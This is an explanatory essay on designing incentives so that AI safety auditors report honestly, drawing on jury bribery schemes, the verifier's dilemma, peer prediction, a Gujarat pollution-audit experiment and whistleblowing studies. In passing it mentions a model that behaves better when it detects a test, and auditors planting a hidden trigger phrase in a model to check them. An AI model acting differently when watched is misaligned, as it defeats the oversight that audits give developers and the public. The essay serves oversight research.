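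A briber can also exploit the jurors' wish to be in the majority. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described such a scheme, which he credited to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs and hold money in escrow. Suppose that a model is unsafe and that each juror in the majority earns *P*, here $100. The developer promises $101 to every juror who votes "safe", but only if most jurors vote "unsafe". The extra dollar is the epsilon. A juror's earnings are then:

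| | You vote "unsafe" (true) | You vote "safe" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "unsafe" | $100 | $101 |
| Most others vote "safe" | $0 | $100 |

Voting "safe" pays each juror more whatever the others do, so everyone votes "safe", the condition for the bribe is not met, and the developer pays nothing. The jurors do not have to expect the bribe to work, because the developer bears the risk of failure. They only have to believe that the developer would pay if the condition were met, which a program holding the money in escrow can guarantee.

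The table leaves out the case where a juror's own vote decides the result. If eleven of 21 jurors vote "unsafe", the true answer, and ten vote "safe", then "unsafe" wins, the ten collect the bribe, and no juror could gain by switching. But each juror would rather be among the ten, and Buterin expects any such arrangement to break down.

Buterin is more hopeful about large deposits, and suggests that if they are large enough, people might be comfortable assuming that no attacker has enough money. That is a poor assumption about an AI developer with $50 million at stake in a launch. If jurors in the minority lose $10,000 each, the developer has to promise each of them more than $10,100. It would owe this to ten jurors at most, so it needs about $101,000 in escrow, which it gets back if the attack succeeds.

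Another idea is to let a later round of voting decide who was right in the earlier one. A briber would then have to corrupt the later rounds as well, but Buterin notes that jurors who expect some future round to be corrupt have reason to vote corruptly now. He adds that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and has survived, possibly because enough miners are altruistic. Jury systems may survive for the same reason, though some already in use have had disputed votes.

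### Why nobody checks when everyone is honest

Even without bribes, people may stop checking because they expect to find nothing. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma in a 2015 paper about blockchains. Miners race to add the next batch of transactions to the ledger, and the winner earns a reward. They are also supposed to check the batches that others add, but checking earns nothing and slows them down. If checking takes more than a moment, a miner who cares only about profit may skip it, and false entries can get through. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for temporarily derailing the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

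AI audits have the same problem if someone is supposed to check the auditors. Suppose a checker can repeat an audit for $50,000 and earns $1 million for exposing a false clean report. Checking pays only if more than 5 per cent of clean reports are false. If penalties push the share of false reports below that, checkers stop, lying becomes safe, and the share rises again. A $10 million bounty lowers the threshold to 0.5 per cent, but no bounty lowers it to zero.

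Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a general version in *It Takes Two*. Suppose that checkers can report only "pass" or "fail", that honest work always passes, and that checking has a cost. Then no system of payments can make it an equilibrium for everyone to be honest all the time. This is because, if everyone else is honest, a checker who reports "pass" without looking is always right and avoids the cost of checking.

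### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, a system that lets people buy computations from strangers. They saw that paying people to check the results would not make them check carefully, and that rewarding them for finding errors would not work if they expected none. So in about one task in a thousand, TrueBit forces the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and anyone who catches it wins a jackpot.

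The jackpot for finding a planted error has to cover all the checks that found nothing. If one task in a thousand has a planted error, the jackpot must be at least a thousand times the cost of a check. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that buyers would pay 5 to 50 times the price of the computation itself to fund the checking. They call the jackpots the system's "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to win them without checking. For instance, someone forced to submit a wrong answer could tip off a friend.

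In an AI audit, the payer would plant a flaw in a model, such as a rare phrase that makes it give instructions for a weapon, and see whether the auditor finds and reports it. There are far too few audits to plant a flaw in only one audit out of a thousand. If the payer planted one in every ten audits, and each audit cost $50,000, the reward for finding the flaw would have to be at least $500,000.

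Planted flaws could also deter an auditor from hiding what it finds. Suppose auditors find planted flaws as often as real ones and cannot tell them apart. Any flaw an auditor hides then has a 50 per cent chance of being a planted one, which the payer knows about. The stake needed to deter a $3 million lie falls to $3 million, however unlikely the real flaws are to cause visible harm. This works better when real flaws are rarer.

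Planting flaws is hard in practice, however. The planted flaws have to resemble real ones closely enough that a search for either would find both, and nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. Neither the auditor nor the developer can know which models have been altered, because a developer that knew could tell the auditor which flaws are real and ask it to hide them. An outsider would therefore have to alter a copy of the developer's model without the developer's knowledge, and make sure that the public never gets that copy.

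### Two proofs that honesty can pay

TrueBit relies on the Ethereum network to settle disputes about whether an answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues combined planted errors with peer prediction so that nobody has to know the truth. Several verifiers examine the same work, which may contain a planted error, and each verifier's payment depends on how its report compares with the others'. Because planted errors are fairly common, a verifier that reports "nothing wrong" without looking will regularly contradict those that looked.

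Zhao and colleagues prove that, when real cheating is rare, payments can be set so that an honest verifier profits on average and one that guesses or misreports loses money. They prove this for two verifiers, then for any number. The proof assumes that the rates at which planted errors occur and verifiers miss them are known, that honest work never looks like cheating, and that verifiers' mistakes are independent. It also assumes that all the other verifiers are honest. If every verifier reports "nothing wrong" without looking, the payments still reward them, at least in the simplest case with one kind of planted error.

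Another proof shows that the scheme tolerates a few dishonest verifiers, depending on the size of the payments. If honest work earns at least $1,000 more than it costs, lying loses at least $1,000, and no payment or fine exceeds $10,000, the scheme tolerates five dishonest verifiers on a panel of 101 but none on a panel of five. Colluders who pool their observations are a harder problem because they can gain by agreeing on a single report. Zhao and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

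Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, study a network whose members store files for customers and audit each other. Goren works for Aptos Labs, which helped create Shelby. The paper's first result is that if the network relies only on members' reports about each other, the only equilibrium without randomising is one in which nobody stores or audits anything and everyone reports that everyone else passed.

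Shelby avoids this by demanding proof for about one in 5,000 reports. A member that reported a pass must then produce the cryptographic evidence it received from the member it audited, and loses at least $1,000 if it cannot. Crystal and colleagues prove that honesty becomes the only equilibrium if the penalty and rewards are large enough. A coalition of fewer than half the members can gain only by skipping audits of each other, and its members still store their files. A small change to the reports would remove that gain.

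The verifier's dilemma remains in this proof's conditions. A member that reports a pass without looking gets caught only if the audited member's evidence was faulty and the network demands proof of that report. The penalty multiplied by the probability of both events has to exceed the cost of an audit. In Shelby, an audit costs about a hundred-thousandth of a cent, so a $1,000 penalty is ample. If an AI audit costs $50,000, one model in a hundred has a flaw, and the payer checks one report in fifty, the penalty has to exceed $250 million.

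Shelby's occasional checks are also never wrong, because anyone can verify the cryptographic evidence. The closest equivalent in an AI audit would be to check that the auditor ran the 5,000 test conversations it charged for. This would catch an auditor that ran only 500, but it would not show that the model is safe.

### Shared tests and shared tools

Peer prediction works only if each auditor learns something about the model independently and the auditors' errors are unrelated. Two auditors can use the same method if their errors come from chance, such as which prompts each happened to draw. The payments fail when the errors come from the method. If both auditors run the same fixed list of prompts, or use the same AI model to grade the answers, they will both miss whatever the list or the grader misses. They could also both miss faults in a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

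Suppose auditor A looks further and finds a flaw that the shared tool missed. A can be almost certain that B, who relied on the tool, will say "safe". With the payments in the example, A earns $116,000 by hiding the flaw and $88,000 by reporting it. Using two AI tools from different companies may not help much if the companies trained them on similar data.

Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on a panel of academic reviewers, where an economist who can guess what computer scientists will think has a reason to adjust the opinion she reports. They recommend asking for separate reports on everything that would help to predict the next reviewer's answer. An auditor could report findings from the standard tool separately from findings made by other means. But if B only ran the tool, the payer has nothing to compare A's extra findings with.

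Auditors must also have no other way to coordinate their reports. This is hard to ensure in a field of a few hundred specialists, many of whom have worked together. They may even coordinate without talking, since each auditor can guess that the other will say "safe" if a developer's last five models all received clean reports.

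## A field experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors

Pollution auditors are easier to check than AI auditors, because a second inspector can go back to the same chimney and measure again. In Gujarat, India, four economists and the state's pollution regulator used repeat measurements to test whether different terms would make auditors more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 factories over two years.

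### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment. The court ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

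Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But the Board's reviews of the reports were mostly a formality, and industry groups went to court to end the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow up on them.

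Audit prices supported this view. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, then around $800. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. An auditor that took them all had to charge more than its rivals for a report the client might like less.

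### The new terms

In each of two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, the economists randomly moved half of the plants to a new system. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, the new system had 233 plants and the old one 240.

A plant in the new system had to accept an auditor that the economists picked at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. This fee covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called backchecks, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. They audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking.

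In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The economists put all the pollutants on a common scale and averaged the gaps between each auditor's readings and the backcheck readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. They used averages because emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting, but an auditor whose readings are consistently low is probably understating them. Averaging also meant that an auditor could offset an understatement of one pollutant by overstating another.

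The economists also needed backchecks at plants in the old system, but auditors who expected them might have changed their behaviour. So the economists waited until the last season of the second year, then sent the same colleges to some of those plants without warning the auditors. They did not pass the results to the Board or use them to set anyone's pay. For the first time, they could compare what auditors reported under the old terms with the pollution the plants released.

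### Readings just under the limit

The clearest example is dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Many auditors seem to have written down a number that would attract no attention, rather than lowering a true reading.

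Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5 per cent under the new one. Auditors under the new system were still not fully honest. They reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the dust limit, while the backchecks found 14 per cent there.

The plants may have caused some of the mismatch. They knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so a plant could have run its filters only on audit days, and an honest auditor would then have recorded a low reading, though that would not easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues add that plants had more reason to do this under the new system, so it would make the reform look less effective than it was.

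The result does not come from better auditors signing up for the new system, either. Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when it worked under the new terms. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck reading from the audit reading, can use only 1,118 matched readings instead of 13,170. Among firms that worked in both systems, this comparison shows an improvement about as large as the overall one, but the improvement could be due to chance.

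A licence that certifies an auditor's good character will not achieve much if the same firm reports honestly on one contract and dishonestly on another. The same applies to accreditation schemes for AI auditors.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network all four economists belong to, reports the fall as 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

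The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because plants with modest violations had little to fear from a truthful report. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the Board threatened to close it or cut off its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

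The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought these readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warned that the figures rest on strong assumptions.

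An AI developer would likewise have little reason to respond to a more honest audit unless a regulator, insurer or customer was likely to act on it.

### Which change did the work

The economists introduced the new terms as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that any part would work alone. An auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If backchecks were the only change, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price would be unable to afford the measurements.

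The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so comparing reports before and after it gives a hint of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second. There was no such jump in the old system. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made auditors more accurate. They cannot be sure, because at the same time auditors had just learned how their first year's work scored, and the economists had made a new draw of auditors.

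There is weaker evidence that backchecks alone improved reporting. During the last season, auditors began to report more accurately on plants in the old system if another of their plants in that system had recently been backchecked, though nobody had threatened them with a penalty.

The best and worst fees differed by only 17,500 rupees, or about $350, so a plant that risked closure could have offered a larger bribe. The theory of bribery suggests that more auditors should have kept lying. Perhaps auditors feared losing their licences, or plants found it awkward to bribe a stranger. Two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find a way around the system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

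Evidence from Italy helps isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. Outside auditors must check every Italian municipality's budget, and in practice the mayor used to choose them. A 2011 law introduced a public draw to select auditors but did not change the fee rules. Each municipality switched to the draw when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare municipalities that switched early with those still waiting.

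Before the reform, 57 per cent of auditors won a second term, and 31 per cent lived in the municipality they audited. Afterwards, both figures fell to about 1 per cent. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, by collecting more property tax rather than cutting spending. The gains came mainly from places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. They were also larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still win another.

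So changing who chooses the auditor can matter even when the fee stays the same. But Italy's National Court of Auditors already reviewed the auditors' reports, which may have partly served as a backcheck. Vannutelli also measured the municipalities' finances, not the accuracy of the reports. Italian municipal auditors advise municipalities as well as check their books, so some of the gain may have come from better advice.

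### What became of the reforms

The Board's leaders approved random assignment, backchecks and fixed fees in 2012, but the court that had created the audits did not agree to the changes until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants across Gujarat, and J-PAL reports that neither auditors nor regulators have any say in the assignments. According to J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required double-checks of the auditors' work.

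By 2019, according to 3ie, still nobody was going back to the sites to repeat the measurements, and officials read the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said that the Board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the others for later. 3ie suspected that the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from existing auditors. The accuracy bonus is not on 3ie's list of the changes that the Board approved.

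Gujarat therefore kept the new way of choosing and paying auditors but dropped the part that could catch a false reading. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on the accuracy of reports since 2015, so the statewide scheme is evidence that a government can adopt such a reform, but not that the weaker version works.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but kept rules under which plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025, India's national government issued rules that assign registered environmental auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's, and that nobody has to publish the audits. An official's visit could serve as a backcheck, but the official may not be impartial when the government owns the plant.

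Italy partly reversed its reform. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the power to appoint the heads of their auditors' committees.

### Backchecks for AI audits

A regulator could copy the flat fee and the random draw fairly directly. Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat result when they recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. But a random draw needs enough candidates. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian pool, whereas AI auditors are few and specialised. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo concentrates on deception and the non-profit SecureBio on biological risks, so a draw for either subject might have only one or two candidates.

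Widening the pool can bring in less expert auditors, and Vannutelli found that the Italian reform worked better when auditors had more expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI audits, but it would also give the auditor and the developer time to become friendly.

Backchecks are harder to copy. Suppose an auditor reports that a model helped with 2 per cent of 5,000 dangerous requests. A second team could draw 1,000 of those requests at random, send them to the same version of the model with the same settings, and grade the answers without seeing the first grades. If it found that the model helped with 5 per cent, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

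To make this possible, the developer would have to keep a copy of the model, and the auditor would have to save every prompt, setting and answer. At present this would often fail. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, or switched to weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded. Many evaluations also depend on prompts and specialist skills that nobody has fully documented. Two teams might therefore get different results even if the first auditor was honest.

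Different parts of an audit would need different checks:

| The auditor's claim | What a second team could do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of requests | Rerun a random sample and grade it blind | Requests unlike those in the test |
| Nobody could defeat the safeguards | Search again with different methods | A flaw that both teams overlook |
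| The developer released the model that the auditor tested | Compare the saved copy with the one customers use | Changes made after the comparison |
| The developer followed its own safety rules | Inspect random records and interview other staff | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| A catastrophe is very unlikely | Review the reasoning | An error that no test would reveal |

Like the engineering colleges in the experiment, the backcheckers would need to know the field without competing with the auditors for contracts. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff, might qualify.

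They would also have to check often enough. If they repeated one audit in five, an auditor that did three audits a year would have a 51 per cent chance of escaping a backcheck. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would be closer to what happened in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic AI audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000, so repeating a fifth of the tests might add $60,000 to $120,000. It could cost much less where the second team only has to rerun saved prompts.

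Unannounced checks also help. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. Backcheckers could test a model already on the market through ordinary customer accounts, so the developer would not know which requests were theirs. The developer might ban those accounts for sending dangerous requests, and the backcheckers would need legal protection for breaking its terms of use. Checks cannot be unannounced for unreleased models or versions without safeguards, because the developer has to supply them.

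Conduct is difficult to check twice. By the time a second interviewer arrives, staff have heard the questions and had time to agree on their answers. Two honest auditors might also read the same meeting notes and disagree about whether managers took a warning seriously. If such disagreements reduced an auditor's pay, the auditor might start reporting whatever it expected the second auditor to report.

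Backchecks are weakest for rare failures, which a second team would usually miss too. An auditor that made up a clean report would look as accurate as one that had run the tests, unless the second team also asked for the records of the original tests.

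## Laboratory experiments on auditors, informers and rewards

Laboratory experiments can test one change at a time, whereas the Gujarat economists had to test their new terms as a package. But the participants in these experiments are mostly students or online workers who earn a few dollars, and none of them risks a career.

### Who hires the auditor

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors violated their independence less often when this power passed from managers to investors, which agrees with the results from Gujarat and Italy. But investors may not always be the right people to choose the auditor, because those who already own shares in an AI developer may prefer a flattering report to the accurate one that a prospective buyer wants.

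A regulator could choose the auditor instead. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* describes an experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China, whose answers showed more independence when a regulator had designated the auditor. Because they were answering a questionnaire, they may have described better behaviour than they would show with a client.

### Bias without a bribe

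Most of the theory is about auditors who know the truth and decide whether to report it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who work for one side can still judge impartially.

In one experiment, 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm judged five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The difference was less than half a case per auditor, but it came only from imagining a different client. These auditors also had reasons to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for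 obstructing justice, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment, with 112 people, paid for accuracy. The participants worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same material about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw. They earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers had nothing to gain from slanting a private figure, so they probably believed their own valuations.

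Some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on their client for up to $10 of future business. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in private bias between these arrangements, but each had about 19 advisers, so they could have missed a moderate difference. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides was still about $5 million.

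The advisers knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the second experiment, their estimates of the bias accounted for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. In the third, 57 per cent of advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 per cent of the valuations were.

A penalty for deliberate lies would not stop this kind of bias, because the auditor believes the report. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A panel could instead take the stake after any wrong report, honest or not, but the auditor would still underestimate the risk of losing it. Suppose an auditor with a $1 million stake thinks its clean report has a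 1 per cent chance of being false, when the real chance is 10 per cent. Even if the panel catches every error, the auditor will put its expected loss at $10,000 when it is really $100,000, so it has too little reason to keep looking.

The effect may be weaker in audits, because the advisers' job was to help one side, whereas an auditor is supposed to be neutral. But an AI auditor that helped a developer design its safety tests and later judged the results would be in much the same position as the advisers.

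### Paying people to report misconduct

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, put 505 participants into groups of five and gave each 100 points, worth €5. One member could make a choice that gained them 20 points, gave a second member 20, cost a third 40, and left the other two unaffected. The three members who saw the choice could each pay 6 points to reveal it to the fifth, who could then punish the wrongdoer. The table shows how many were willing to pay to reveal the choice.

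| Incentive | Everyone | Gained from the misconduct | Unaffected | Harmed by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| An instruction to report | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of €0.50 | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of €2.50 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of €0.50 for silence | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of €2.50 for silence | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The size of the reward mattered mainly to people who had gained from the misconduct. Employees who own shares in an AI developer are in a similar position if the company cuts a safety test short to launch sooner. Fines for staying silent worked best, but Schmolke and Utikal point out that an authority that needs informers seldom knows whom to fine.

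In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested whether employees would report a manager to whom they might feel loyal. The 471 participants, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, earned $29 on average. Some formed three-person firms and did tasks together that built team spirit. Each firm's manager could then break the law to double a fund shared with the two employees, but doing so cost each of six "members of the public" $1. Reporting the manager cost an employee $2.50 and, in half of the conditions, also earned a $5 reward. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew about the harm and whether they could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

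| What the public knew and could do | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send messages | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send messages | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. It is less clear whether they prevented misconduct. Managers broke the law somewhat less often when employees could earn rewards, but so few broke it at all that the difference could be due to chance. In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, six of 18 potential wrongdoers misbehaved when the reward was €2.50, compared with one of 17 when there was no incentive.

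Neither experiment can show whether rewards cause false accusations. In the first, a report revealed what the wrongdoer had chosen, and in the second, employees said only what they would do if the manager broke the law. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) did allow false reports, in an experiment where reporting could protect an employee from dismissal. When protection was easy to get, employees made more true reports and more false ones, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Requiring firmer evidence reduced the problem. This fits the theoretical result that large rewards are safest when false accusations are easy to expose.

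### Does money crowd out conscience?

People often report wrongdoing because they think reporting it is right. A reward might weaken that motive, an effect economists and psychologists call crowding out. If the effect is strong enough, paying for reports produces fewer of them.

Butler and colleagues found that when the public knew about the harm, the chance of receiving messages increased reporting only if there was also a reward. They had expected rewards to make the prospect of public approval less motivating, because whistleblowers who took money would fear looking greedy.

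One result from Butler and her colleagues does suggest crowding out. When the public knew about the harm but could not send messages, five of 22 employees would report without a reward and five of 24 with one. The researchers had not predicted this. They speculate that the moral motive may have been strongest in this situation and that the reward displaced it.

A field experiment provides stronger evidence. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2023) asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Among employees who read examples of the penalties that absentees might face, payment reduced the share who reported an absence from 15 to 10 per cent. Among those guaranteed that nobody would forward their reports to the government, payment raised the share from 6 to 12 per cent. Employees seem to have objected to being paid to harm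 a colleague, not to being paid for information.

*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) also found that reward programmes can reduce reporting in some contexts. Setting a minimum amount for reward eligibility might have this effect. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) cites the US tax agency, which pays a reward only when at least $2 million is in dispute. An employee who knows of a smaller fraud might decide it is not worth reporting.

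Crowding out therefore seems to happen, but far from always. In the two laboratory experiments on rewards, informing cost a near-stranger a few dollars, and most informers responded to money. The Afghan employees could get a colleague punished, and payment put some of them off. Schmolke and Utikal add that a reward smaller than €0.50 might have backfired in their experiment too. For AI, these results give little reason to worry about bounties for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, since claiming one gets no colleague into trouble, but small rewards for reporting a manager or teammate are riskier.

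### Peer prediction with real people

Peer prediction pays reporters according to how their reports compare with one another. Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but so is everyone giving the same answer every time. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested which equilibrium people would choose.

Nearly 2,000 US workers on the online job platform Mechanical Turk played a game about Halloween, most of them in groups of three or four. In each round, the group visited a house that gave out either mostly M&M's or mostly gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. Players could not talk to each other but could see a summary of the others' earlier reports. They earned $1 plus a bonus of $0.10 to $1.50.

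In the first version, players earned most when they all reported M&M's. By the last round, 46 per cent of groups had settled on reporting M&M's whatever candy they received, and no more than 5 per cent had settled on reporting honestly. In the second version, players earned the same for agreeing on either candy, and 36 per cent of groups settled on reporting gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

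Gao and colleagues then tried two more complex payment rules for groups of four, designed to make unanimous answers unattractive. Under one, players could expect $0.50 a round if everyone was honest but only $0.15 if everyone gave the same answer. Very few groups settled on a single answer under these rules, but none settled on honesty. Many players seemed to be choosing almost at random.

A flat payment of $0.90 a round worked better than any of these rules. Two-thirds of the players who received it told the truth throughout the game. The comparison favors flat pay, however, because telling the truth took no effort, unlike an audit, and these players had nobody to coordinate with. The experiment still gives reason to doubt peer prediction for AI audits. If strangers could coordinate within 20 rounds without talking, a few specialists who know each other probably could too.

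Other tests had better results. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that truthful answers, as judged by Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, would earn a larger donation to charity. In that group, 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. The psychologists answered only once and had no payment table to study, so they had little chance to learn a better strategy than honesty.

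*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tested peer prediction with small business owners in India, who judged which of their neighbours' businesses would grow fastest. The owners distorted their answers when these could influence who received a cash grant, and peer prediction payments made them more truthful. In *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014), peer prediction performed about as well in online opinion polls as prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome.

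Newer payment rules are designed to discourage reporters from always giving the same answer. They pay two reporters when their reports on the same item agree and deduct an amount when their reports on different items agree. An auditor that called every model safe would gain nothing on average, because its reports would match the other auditor's as often on different models as on the same model. These rules work only if each auditor reports on several items, and they cannot distinguish honest agreement from a shared mistake.

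Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated such a rule and several others using three million grades that students on the online course platform edX had given each other. None of the rules rewarded effort much, because careful graders often disagreed. AI auditors may well disagree as often. The simulation used existing grades, so it could not show how students would have responded to the payments.

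### Small sums and larger ones

The laboratory results are a poor guide to how large a reward must be. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, a $2.50 charge represented everything a whistleblower might suffer, and a $5 reward more than covered it. An employee who reports an AI developer may risk years of salary and the chance of another job in a small industry.

The laboratory results match those from Gujarat most closely on the effect of who the auditor works for. Accountants judged the same accounts differently depending on who they imagined their client to be, and audit firms in Gujarat reported differently on the same kinds of plant depending on their contract. Moore and colleagues' experiments also support the Gujarat economists' doubt that better pay would be enough by itself, since advisers on a flat fee still favoured their clients.

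The evidence on accuracy bonuses looks less consistent. The bonus in Gujarat seems to have made auditors more accurate, while the advisers in the laboratory stayed biased despite theirs. The advisers' $3 bonus may have been too small. The type of error may also matter. Auditors in Gujarat who had invented readings could take the measurements instead, but the advisers could not correct a bias whose size they did not know. If this second explanation is right, an accuracy bonus would improve an AI auditor's count of harmful answers more than its opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

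## Records of markets where the audited party pays

Companies have paid for their own credit ratings and financial audits for decades, so these markets show what happens when the audited party pays and far more than a few dollars is at stake. The Gujarat economists assigned payers at random, but nobody did so in these markets, so each study is only as good as the comparison it uses.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

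A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D. Rating agencies used to charge investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

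Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. The difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average increase saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest.

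A higher rating may also be a more accurate one, which weakens this result. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that the agencies became better and faster at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, compared with agencies that still charged investors. The paper suggests that a contract with the issuer gives an agency access to private information. Both papers could be right, since S&P may have learned more about every company and also been more lenient with the ones that paid most. AI auditors who need a contract to get deeper access face the same trade-off.

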